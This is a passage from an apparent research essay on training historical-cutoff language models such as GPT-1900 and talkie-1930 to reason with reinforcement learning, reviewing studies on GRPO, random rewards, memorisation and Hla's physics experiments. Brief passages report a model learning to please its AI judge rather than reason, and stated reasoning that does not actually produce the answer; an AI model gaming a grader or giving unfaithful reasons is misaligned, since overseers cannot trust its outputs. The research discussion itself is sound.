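- (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer
- (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong answer

The training program raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other six. A correct answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same +1.73 as one reached by sound reasoning.

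Most versions also limit how far one step can move the model, a technique called clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, a step stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 20% above its old value. A token that started at 0.50 can reach 0.60, while one that started at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Clipping is important in the dispute about random rewards discussed below.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are correct. So the model's existing success rate, *p*, largely determines how much it can learn. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 83% when the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts but only 7.7% when it succeeds on 1%. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the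 shortage of rewards is especially severe when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model. A 1913 model solving modern competition problems is an extreme case.

A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions will still get at least one answer right in 90% of groups, but its rewards will then depend on luck rather than on its working. Several period models score near the guessing rate on school science, so a researcher would do better to use questions with numerical answers.

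### Puzzles without modern content

Bare arithmetic is the safest material, because a program can generate it in unlimited amounts. *Reasoning Gym*, an open library released in 2025, generates more than a hundred kinds of task in areas such as arithmetic, algebra and logic. Each kind has its own checker, and researchers can adjust the difficulty of most of them, so training could begin with problems that a weak model solves one time in five. Researchers would have to leave out the tasks that involve computer code.

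Another suitable task is the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A reader in 1850 could have played it after learning the rules.

A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model invents short programming exercises and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The exercises are in Python, which no period model has seen, so a period model would need a notation from its own era instead, such as George Boole's algebra of logic (1854).

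Textbooks are the most natural source of math problems for a model that already reads old prose. Nineteenth-century publishers sold arithmetic books with answer keys, which a program can use to check the model's answers. Scanning errors could make a key wrong, however, and the model might have memorized the answers if the same book was in its training text. Changing the numbers in each problem and recalculating the answer would address both problems.

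Word problems also carry values. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems from 2021, is modern throughout. One of its problems concerns a 200-gigabyte download that Windows interrupts. That problem would be easy to spot, but it would be harder to find every problem that reflects modern assumptions about who earns wages or owns a business.

Old schoolbooks have the opposite fault, and Confederate ones are worth checking for examples. Historians often quote Lemuel Johnson's *An Elementary Arithmetic* (1864) for a problem about how many soldiers can whip 49 Yankees if one can whip seven. GRPO changes the probabilities of what the model writes, not of the problem it is given, so rewarding the answer "seven" doesn't directly reward contempt for Yankees. But the model's working usually repeats some of the problem. If the model had to calculate the total price of a group of slaves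 in thousands of problems, training would keep rewarding working that treats people as goods.

### Does the training add ability?

The best-known demonstration is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from the 671-billion-parameter base version of its V3 model and applied GRPO without first showing it any example solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the only rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had used the required format.

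*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over many attempts. The model's written reasoning also became hard to read and mixed several languages.

R1-Zero is encouraging for period models because it suggests that a researcher could skip modern instruction examples. But DeepSeek's base model was about fifty times the size of talkie-1930 and could already solve some of the problems. At its success rate of 15.6%, a group of eight sampled answers contains at least one correct answer 74% of the time.

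*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of R1-Zero's skill was new by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get.

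The researchers compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one closely tracked training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

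A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. Its average accuracy is 15.5%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. If training raises A to 80% and lowers B to zero, average accuracy rises to 40%, but the model can now solve only A. Training could easily have this effect, because the model rarely produces a correct answer to B for GRPO to reward, while the updates from A keep changing the model.

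I think guessing is a poor explanation for the base models' correct answers after enough attempts, though Yue and colleagues checked only a small number of solutions by hand. They read the working for the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound working. Their result also held in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

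The researchers found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* adds that DeepSeek got better results by distilling its large model into small ones than by applying the same reinforcement learning to the small ones directly. But every available teacher model that reasons well is modern, so anyone who wants to keep a period model free of modern content can't use the method that works best for small models.

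If moral answers behave like mathematical ones, the base model could probably already give any critical answer that appears after training. For example, the base model might condemn the exclusion of women from the vote once in a thousand attempts, and the trained model once in ten. That increase wouldn't show that the model had worked out anything new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies to Yue and colleagues and accepts much of their diagnosis. When a model never solves a problem, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, so standard training tends to stay within what the base model can already do. But the paper argues that a curriculum can take a model further. For a period model, the curriculum might begin with one-step sums and add steps as the model's success rate rises.

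### Habits that must already be there

Two models with similar success rates can improve by very different amounts under the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

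The researchers looked for four habits in the models' working:

- checking a result
- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that has failed
- setting a smaller goal on the way to the main one
- working backwards from the target

Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama before the training, and its scores improved as checking and backtracking became more common. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they displayed the habits. Fine-tuning on solutions with meaningless placeholder text in place of the working left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

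Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a modern model from Anthropic, wrote these example solutions, so training a period model on them would leak modern content into it. In a more promising second experiment, the researchers collected mathematical web pages that already contained the habits, had another modern model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again matched Qwen, while training on similar pages without the habits helped little.

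Period text might supply the same habits, but examples could be scarce. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were infrequent even in web pages about mathematics, and they are probably rarer in printed books, since authors usually remove their false starts. One exception is Plato's *Meno*, published in Benjamin Jowett's English translation in 1871, in which Socrates asks an enslaved boy to double the area of a square. The boy doubles the side, sees that this makes the square four times as large, and fails once more before he reaches the answer. Wrong answers did no harm in the experiment, so even dialogues that end in failure might be useful. Someone would still have to find enough of them and select them without rewriting them in modern prose.

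Moral criticism can also draw on these habits. A model has to check a new statement against an earlier one to notice that "women should not vote" conflicts with "taxpayers should vote", and it has to backtrack to reject the first statement after making it. Training that strengthens checking and backtracking in arithmetic might therefore help with moral criticism, but Gandhi and colleagues tested only whether the habits helped with Countdown and expected the useful habits to vary with the task.

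### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answers were correct, including rewards assigned at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

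The gain is surprising because a coin toss gives a model no information about which answers are right. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was responsible. Clipping lets a token that starts at a probability of 0.50 rise much further in one step than a token that starts at 0.01, so random updates might gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often wrote its reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

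Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorized answers instead of using general reasoning.

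The third explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training problems that its authors believe were not in Qwen's training data. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the paper's case is that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal.

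The memory explanation is the most worrying here, because puzzle training might make a period model retrieve Mill's arguments, just as random rewards may have made Qwen retrieve answers to MATH-500.

The most useful recent evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used copies of OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, so the amount of training text varied while the model's size and design stayed the same. The first stage of training used mostly web text, and the second, called mid-training, used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused material. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to each copy, using newly generated arithmetic word problems and either correct or random rewards.

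| Copy of OLMo 2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | – | 26.8 points |

The earliest copy learned almost nothing, even with correct rewards. The copy from the end of the first stage solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but correct rewards raised that to between 61.5% and 90.5%, depending on the run. Random rewards produced no large gains until mid-training, and their effects were erratic even then. They lowered the accuracy of one mid-training copy by an average of 11.8 points.

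A program had generated the problems, so the models couldn't have memorized them, and stored answers can't be the whole explanation. A low initial success rate also doesn't show how much a model can learn. Mao and colleagues compared two copies that both began at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. The second copy must have had some useful ability that its initial score didn't reveal.

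Another experiment replaced the arithmetic problems with strings of random tokens, kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and gave random rewards. Accuracy on real problems began at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. So a model can change a good deal even when neither the problems nor the rewards contain anything to learn from, provided the prompt calls up something it can already do. A moral change after puzzle training could likewise come mainly from the request for reasoning rather than from the puzzles.

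### A model whose whole education is known

These disputes arise partly because outsiders don't know exactly what Qwen and Llama were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and put the same calculations into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct.

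In the first experiment, the base model learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then applied GRPO on problems of varying difficulty and allowed up to 128 attempts per test problem. On the familiar problems, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the training problems had eleven to fourteen operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on harder problems as well, including some with fifteen to twenty operations. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 42%.

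This plausibly reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming tasks that the base models' training had covered well, which left little room for new ability to appear. Reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacked, but the training problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. Artificial arithmetic is much tidier than ordinary language, so I wouldn't rely on the exact thresholds.

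The second experiment is closer to moral reasoning. The base model learned problems of every difficulty in one setting but only simple two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the training text, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to that setting. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with twenty operations.

A period corpus easily passes a test of this kind for moral argument, since sermons, pamphlets and parliamentary debates are full of inferences about rights and duties. But half of the experiment's reinforcement learning problems came from the second setting, so the model earned rewards there too. A model trained only on puzzles would earn no reward for moral inferences, and this experiment gives no reason to expect the skill to transfer without that reward.

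Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training on suitable problems before reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A researcher could similarly mid-train a period model on worked examples from period textbooks, which would add no modern content.

In the final experiment, accuracy on the harder problems rose by 4–5 percentage points when the reward depended on the steps as well as the answer. Ordinary puzzle training rewards only the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how this affects a model's reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and seeing how much the answer changes. If the answer hardly changes, the reasoning did little to produce it. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to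 prevent this. A puzzle-trained period model might therefore cite a contradiction as its reason for rejecting a belief even though the contradiction had no influence on the rejection.

### Using the period corpus as the checker

Two methods replace the answer key with ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the beginning of a passage, writes out some reasoning, and predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise.

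Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on competition problems and their solutions. Before this training, the model predicted the easiest of three groups of tokens with 41.6% accuracy when it answered directly, but only 3.3% when it reasoned first. Its accuracy with reasoning rose to 45.1% after the training. After later reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, it scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model.

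But the starting model had already learned to reason through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, point out that this makes it unclear whether the method would help a base model. Their own method gives a graded reward. It compares the probability of the real next token after the model has written a thought with the probability that a slightly older, averaged copy of the model gives it without one:

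reward = ln(probability with the thought) − ln(probability without it)

If a thought raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, the reward is ln 3 = 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −1.39. Every thought gets an informative score, so the method avoids the problem of groups where every answer is wrong.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After all the models had gone through the same post-training, the one trained with the method scored 42.5% and the one given ordinary training scored 39.9%. The method also worked on general web text.

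This is attractive for a period model because the reward is computed from the corpus, without a modern judge or answer key. On moral questions, though, it can discourage good inferences. In *Dred Scott*, Taney admits that "all men" would seem to cover the whole human family. A model predicting his next sentence might reason that the principle therefore applies to the enslaved, or that a judge who wants to protect slavery will now look for an exception. The second thought predicts the sentence much better, so it would receive the higher reward, and training would discourage the first even though it is the better moral inference.

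On a page by Douglass, by contrast, a thought that spots the contradiction would be rewarded, because it would help to predict what he wrote. The method would therefore make the model better at following each author's reasoning, whether the author attacks slavery or defends it. It would not train the model to favor Douglass's views in its own answers, and it would not reward an argument that nobody in the period made.

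A researcher could avoid most of this by using only mathematical text, such as editions of Euclid and worked examples from arithmetic books. Training would then reward reasoning that predicts proofs and sums. The method would become another form of puzzle training, with the advantage that nobody needs to extract the answers.

### What to expect from a period model

The OLMo 2 experiments allow a rough forecast of whether puzzle training would work. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by the tokens it reads. By this measure, talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, used about as much computation as the OLMo 2 copy that had read 462 billion tokens. Mao and colleagues found that training with correct rewards brought that copy to only 8.5% on arithmetic word problems. TypewriterLM used less than a third as much computation. GPT-1900,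 if it read its text once, used less than the OLMo 2 copy that learned almost nothing, which is consistent with its developer's failed attempt to train it on mathematics.

Simple logic may be a better place to begin than arithmetic. The same 462-billion-token copy of OLMo 2 reached 97.5%, against 25% for guessing, on questions about invented facts, some of which required it to combine two facts. Combining facts is also closer to moral criticism than arithmetic is, because a model does much the same thing when it combines "taxpayers should vote" with "many women pay taxes". I therefore expect simple logic to work on talkie-1930 before arithmetic does, although OLMo 2 read modern web text and the comparison ignores differences in what the two models learned from each token.

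If the training works, the model should check its statements more often, retract them more readily, and rely on the lines of argument it was already most likely to produce. None of the experiments described here scored a moral answer, and their rewards would not favour criticism over defence. A model that has learned to check its work might notice that women pay taxes and cannot vote. It could then go back and reject the exclusion, or it could add that husbands vote on behalf of the whole household, a common reply at the time that probably appears in its training text more often than the objection.

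## Attempts to train period models to reason

Only one developer appears to have published an attempt to train a period model to reason, and his subject was physics. In *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla (2026) describes giving a model with a 1900 cutoff some of the evidence that led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity, to see whether it could reach similar ideas. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) treats this as an attempt at a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

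Hla's experiment required his model to explain why a belief of its era could not be right. Although Hla wasn't studying morality, no other experiment has come as close to asking a period model for a consistency-based critique.

### How Hla trained GPT-1900

GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens. Hla trained it further on period physics texts, then on about 53,000 instruction pairs so that it would answer questions. According to Luo and colleagues, a modern language model wrote the replies in these pairs. Finally, Hla applied reinforcement learning on contradictions drawn from physics texts, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scoring the answers.

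The photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, is an example of such a contradiction. If light is a wave that delivers its energy continuously, brighter light should give each electron more energy. Experiments showed that brighter light releases more electrons, but not more energetic ones, and that red light releases none from many metals, however bright it is. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light arrives in packets whose energy depends on its colour. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which is enough, but a packet of red light carries only about 1.8.

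Hla used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. He built GPT-1900 with nanochat, an open-source kit for training small chat models. Nanochat's version of REINFORCE, documented in *chat rl*, leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.25 and the others get −0.15, −0.05 and −0.05. Training makes the last answer more likely, even if a physicist would call all four wrong. A judge that gives partial credit can therefore train a model that never fully solves a problem, which a right-or-wrong checker can't do.

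Hla built the physics reasoning models on a filtered set of 32,489 instruction pairs, about six in ten of the total. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the filter removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". The last phrase probably means that some of the replies written by the modern model reflected its own morality. Removing them was sensible for a physics project, but it means that the only period model with published reasoning training learned to converse from examples that avoided moral opinions. If it offered no opinion on women's suffrage, that would therefore tell us little.

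### What failed

Hla tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and physics. Neither attempt worked, probably because the model hardly ever produced a correct answer for the training to reinforce.

He also tried rewarding the model for its own certainty, which requires no judge or answer key. The model collapsed within a few dozen steps, which is unsurprising because a model can become more certain by repeating a phrase until the next word is obvious. Preventing repetition would still leave a problem on moral questions, since a period model is likely to be most certain of what its era said most often.

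The third failure is the most relevant to whether practice on puzzles can lead a model to moral criticism. Hla hoped that training in general reasoning would carry over to physics, but the physics score stalled at 0.4. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a version trained directly on physics contradictions, lists a score of 0.58, apparently on the same evaluation. If general reasoning training transfers poorly to physics, where the arguments still involve quantities and causes, there is little reason to expect it to transfer better to the rights of women.

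The 0.58 is probably slightly too high. It comes from step 385, which Hla chose because the evaluation score peaked there, and a peak usually includes some luck. He also had many versions to choose from. *GPT-1900 Drafts*, which he posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the username mhla, lists more than thirty experimental models from February and March 2026, including one trained on mathematics, five fine-tuned on worked reasoning and about a dozen trained on contradictions or "discovery". So many attempts also make it less likely that a single badly chosen setting caused the failures.

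### What the model managed

Given the evidence on the photoelectric effect, GPT-1900 sometimes answered that light carries its energy in definite amounts. This is the central idea of Einstein's explanation, but it falls far short of the equation for calculating the energy of the ejected electrons.

Hla also gave GPT-1900 a version of Einstein's elevator thought experiment. In a closed lift accelerating upwards, far from any planet, a dropped ball meets the floor exactly as it would in a lift standing still on Earth, and a passenger can't tell the difference from inside. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and built general relativity on this idea. GPT-1900 suggested a similar equivalence.

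Hla doubts these answers for several reasons, including that irrelevant assumptions easily derailed the model. A moral argument from 1900 contains many more such assumptions than a physics problem does, so this weakness would probably be a bigger problem there.

He also thinks the model probably learned to write answers that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores highly. The judge's training data includes Einstein's conclusions, so an answer that mentions definite amounts of energy may score well even if the argument before it makes no sense. A model could learn which kinds of conclusion score well without learning to reason its way to them. A modern judge of moral answers would create the same problem, because its training data includes the outcome of the argument over women's suffrage.

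The strongest evidence against crediting reinforcement learning with these conclusions is that a version without instruction tuning reaches many of them too. Whatever produced them was therefore largely in place before the reinforcement learning began. Yue and colleagues found much the same with modern models on mathematics, where training mostly made the models give answers they could already produce more often.

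It is also unclear how the earlier version got these ideas. mhla writes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". A few pages about light quanta in that data could explain the photoelectric answer without any reasoning. Hla has trained a second line of models from a stricter base, with five passes over physics texts he filtered for anachronisms. If those models also propose that light comes in definite amounts, leakage becomes a much weaker explanation.

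Even if the model did infer its answers, it had a lot of help. The prompt supplied the awkward observation, and the training was based on the assumption that nineteenth-century physics could not explain it. The equivalent test of moral reasoning would be to give a model the three statements about taxes, women and the vote, tell it that they conflict, and ask why. Hla's experiment didn't test the harder task of noticing a conflict without being told.

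### How far physics resembles morality

The parallel with moral criticism depends on how a reasoner decides which belief to give up. In physics an experiment can help, because some of the conflicting statements are observations that anyone with the equipment can repeat. Suppose a physicist gives the wave theory of light a credence of 0.95 and the photoelectric measurements a credence of 0.999. The log-odds measure used for the beliefs about slavery gives 2.94 for the theory and 6.91 for the measurements. The physicist gives up the theory because its value is lower, however long physicists have believed it. No statement in the argument about women's suffrage is as well established as the measurements and also settles whether the exclusion is right.

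The contrast is less sharp than it looks, however. An observation can show that something is wrong without showing what. By 1916, Robert Millikan's measurements of the photoelectric effect agreed with Einstein's equation, but he still rejected the idea of light packets.

General relativity is an even less straightforward case. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reports Zahavy's argument that Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis when Einstein began work on general relativity. Zahavy thinks Einstein got his idea by imagining what an observer in a falling elevator would experience, and that language models lack the bodily experience this requires. If he is right, the elevator problem tests something models can't learn from text. But GPT-1900 received the thought experiment in words, so it only had to draw the conclusion, not invent the scene.

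The elevator thought experiment is also closer to moral argument than the photoelectric effect is, because it involves no surprising measurement. Einstein took two things that physicists had treated separately, a body's weight and its resistance to being pushed, and asked why they always match. Douglass did something similar with the foreign and domestic slave trades. Both men compared two similar cases and asked what justified treating them differently.

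The cutoff date can change which ideas a consistency test favours. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) works through a test that favours a new theory when it fits the principles physicists have already established. In 1900 these included absolute time and gravity that acts instantly at a distance. General relativity violates both, so the test would have strongly disfavoured it. If the test instead starts from special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, it favours general relativity.

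That change came after GPT-1900's cutoff but before the 1911 cutoff that Hassabis suggested. A perfectly consistent reasoner who had read only what GPT-1900 was trained on should probably have defended Newton. Similarly, models with cutoffs of 1850 and 1913 might reason equally well about the morality of a practice and reach opposite conclusions, because the later model starts from principles that had gained acceptance in between.

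*The Coherence Principle* also points out that physicists accepted general relativity because of its empirical successes. The best known came in 1919, when astronomers used an eclipse to measure how far the sun bends starlight. The nearest moral equivalent is probably emancipation, which Elizabeth Anderson treats as an experiment. Predictions about free labour mattered a great deal to the argument, but someone could get them all wrong and still be right that slavery was unjust.

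### What other period models can do

GPT-1900 was a poor candidate for reasoning training because it scored no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge. Larger period models do better. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The fourth column covers HellaSwag questions the researchers had rewritten in older prose.

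For the last column, they asked the instruction-tuned version of each period model about events from before its cutoff. An answer counted only if it gave the correct year and added some correct information.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older prose | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% | 6.2% |
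| talkie-1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, 1.55B) | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% | – |

On ordinary HellaSwag, talkie-1930 only matches GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters. On a version in older prose, it scores eleven percentage points higher than GPT-2 XL and does almost as well as Qwen3-4B. A researcher who tests a period model's reasoning in modern English will therefore underestimate it.

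Before instruction tuning, talkie recalled only 2.9% of the events. The improvement after tuning probably came mostly from learning how to answer questions, although some of the instruction examples came from encyclopedias and may have taught it a few facts. Base models can evidently contain much more knowledge than their answers show, and the same may be true of moral arguments.

Even so, talkie does poorly on questions about its own era. When Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers to the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, the instruction-tuned talkie scored 22.6, slightly below the 25.5 of Qwen2.5 7B, a modern model about half its size. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a commercial model from Google, scored 98.2. This is a problem for moral criticism too, because arguments like Douglass's require recalling the statutes to find conflicts with them.

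Comparing talkie with its modern twin, which was trained on web text, shows how much of talkie's weakness comes from the old text. Levine and colleagues found that the twin did better on average, mostly because of knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models' scores were similarly close on basic language understanding and numeracy.

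Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription explains part of what remains. Most old text that models train on is transcribed from scanned pages by software that makes many mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

They also tested whether period models could write programs in Python, which dates from 1991. The prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had a hundred attempts at each problem. The period models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet.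 The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which took a real but short inference about how to reverse an unfamiliar procedure.

A Hugging Face user, ricdomolm, then gave talkie far more help with programming. *talkie-1930-coder* describes fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 records of a coding agent fixing software bugs, then testing it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair faults in real Python projects. Over five runs, the model fixed an average of 20 tasks, or 4.48%. *talkie-web-coder* reports that the modern twin, fine-tuned the same way, fixed 5.75%. The period model fixed between 16 and 23 tasks per run and the twin between 23 and 31, so the gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

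A base model trained only on text up to 1930, apart from some leaked later documents, can evidently learn a complicated modern skill. But it learned by imitating worked examples, not through reinforcement learning, and the examples were entirely modern, so the resulting model is no longer a period model in any useful sense. Its near tie with the twin suggests that starting from old text isn't a great handicap when a model learns something new, although the 100,000 coding sessions may have taught both models most of what they know about programming.

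### Too little scale, or a limit of the method?

GPT-1900 may have failed because it was too small and was trained on too little text, or because this kind of training can't do what Hla wanted. Evidence from other models supports the first explanation for the failure with mathematics. TypewriterLM used about 14 times as much computation as GPT-1900, and talkie-1930 about 47 times as much, measured as parameters multiplied by training tokens. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, which is the same size as GPT-1900, on about 40 billion tokens, but it still used far less computation than talkie-1930.

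*nanochat d34 rl* reports results for a modern model built with nanochat, the same kit used for GPT-1900. Both models have 34 layers. Reinforcement learning raised the modern model's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, from 13.3% to 23.1%, so the method can work on a small model that already solves some of the problems. A basic fault in the algorithm is therefore an unlikely explanation for Hla's failure, although the two models also differ in their training text and instruction examples.

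The same results are less encouraging about transfer. Practice at school mathematics raised the model's score on word problems by almost ten percentage points, but its score fell from 72.1% to 71.3% on ARC-Easy and from 10.4% to 6.7% on a programming test. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, it stayed at about 43%. These results come from one run of one small model, so they don't rule out transfer. But together with Hla's stalled physics score, they suggest that a period model could learn its puzzles well and still give the same moral answers as before.

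A larger model would not remove Hla's other doubts either. It would probably be better at working out which answers a judge rewards. It would also have learned more from its training text, including the period's own dissent and any later material that leaked in, so it would be harder to tell whether it had inferred an idea or remembered it. The model's small size therefore better explains why training with verifiable rewards failed, while the doubts about GPT-1900's successes come from the method.

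GPT-1900's short context window is a separate limit. The window holds 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, including both the question and the reasoning, so the model can hardly reason at length about a moral question. TypewriterLM's window is four times as long, which would make it easier to test whether longer reasoning leads a period model to criticize the values of its era.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published reasoning training for talkie-1930, TypewriterLM or the Ranke models. Levine and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning on talkie, but they used it to make the model follow instructions, with a Claude model as the judge.

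An existing method could separate the effects of scale and old text. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to copies saved during training, as Mao and colleagues did with OLMo 2, but it trains its own one-billion-parameter model from scratch. Doing this with a period corpus would show how much old text a model must be trained on before puzzle training starts to work.

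A quicker test would train talkie-1930 and its modern twin on the same puzzles with the same right-or-wrong rewards, since both base models can be downloaded. If both improved, old text would not prevent the first step, learning to reason, and researchers could go on to ask talkie about morals. If neither improved, the problem would probably be scale. If only the twin improved, the period text would lack something that reasoning training needs, perhaps the worked solutions and visible self-correction that Gandhi and colleagues found useful.

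## Experiments on moral judgement after reasoning training or longer thinking

Nobody has yet tested whether better or longer reasoning changes a period model's moral answers, but researchers can study the question in modern models, which already reason well. Every model in the experiments below was trained on modern ethical writing, so any criticism it makes could be recalled from that training. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much reasoning changes a model's moral answers than of the direction in which it would change a period model's.

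### From mathematics to other subjects

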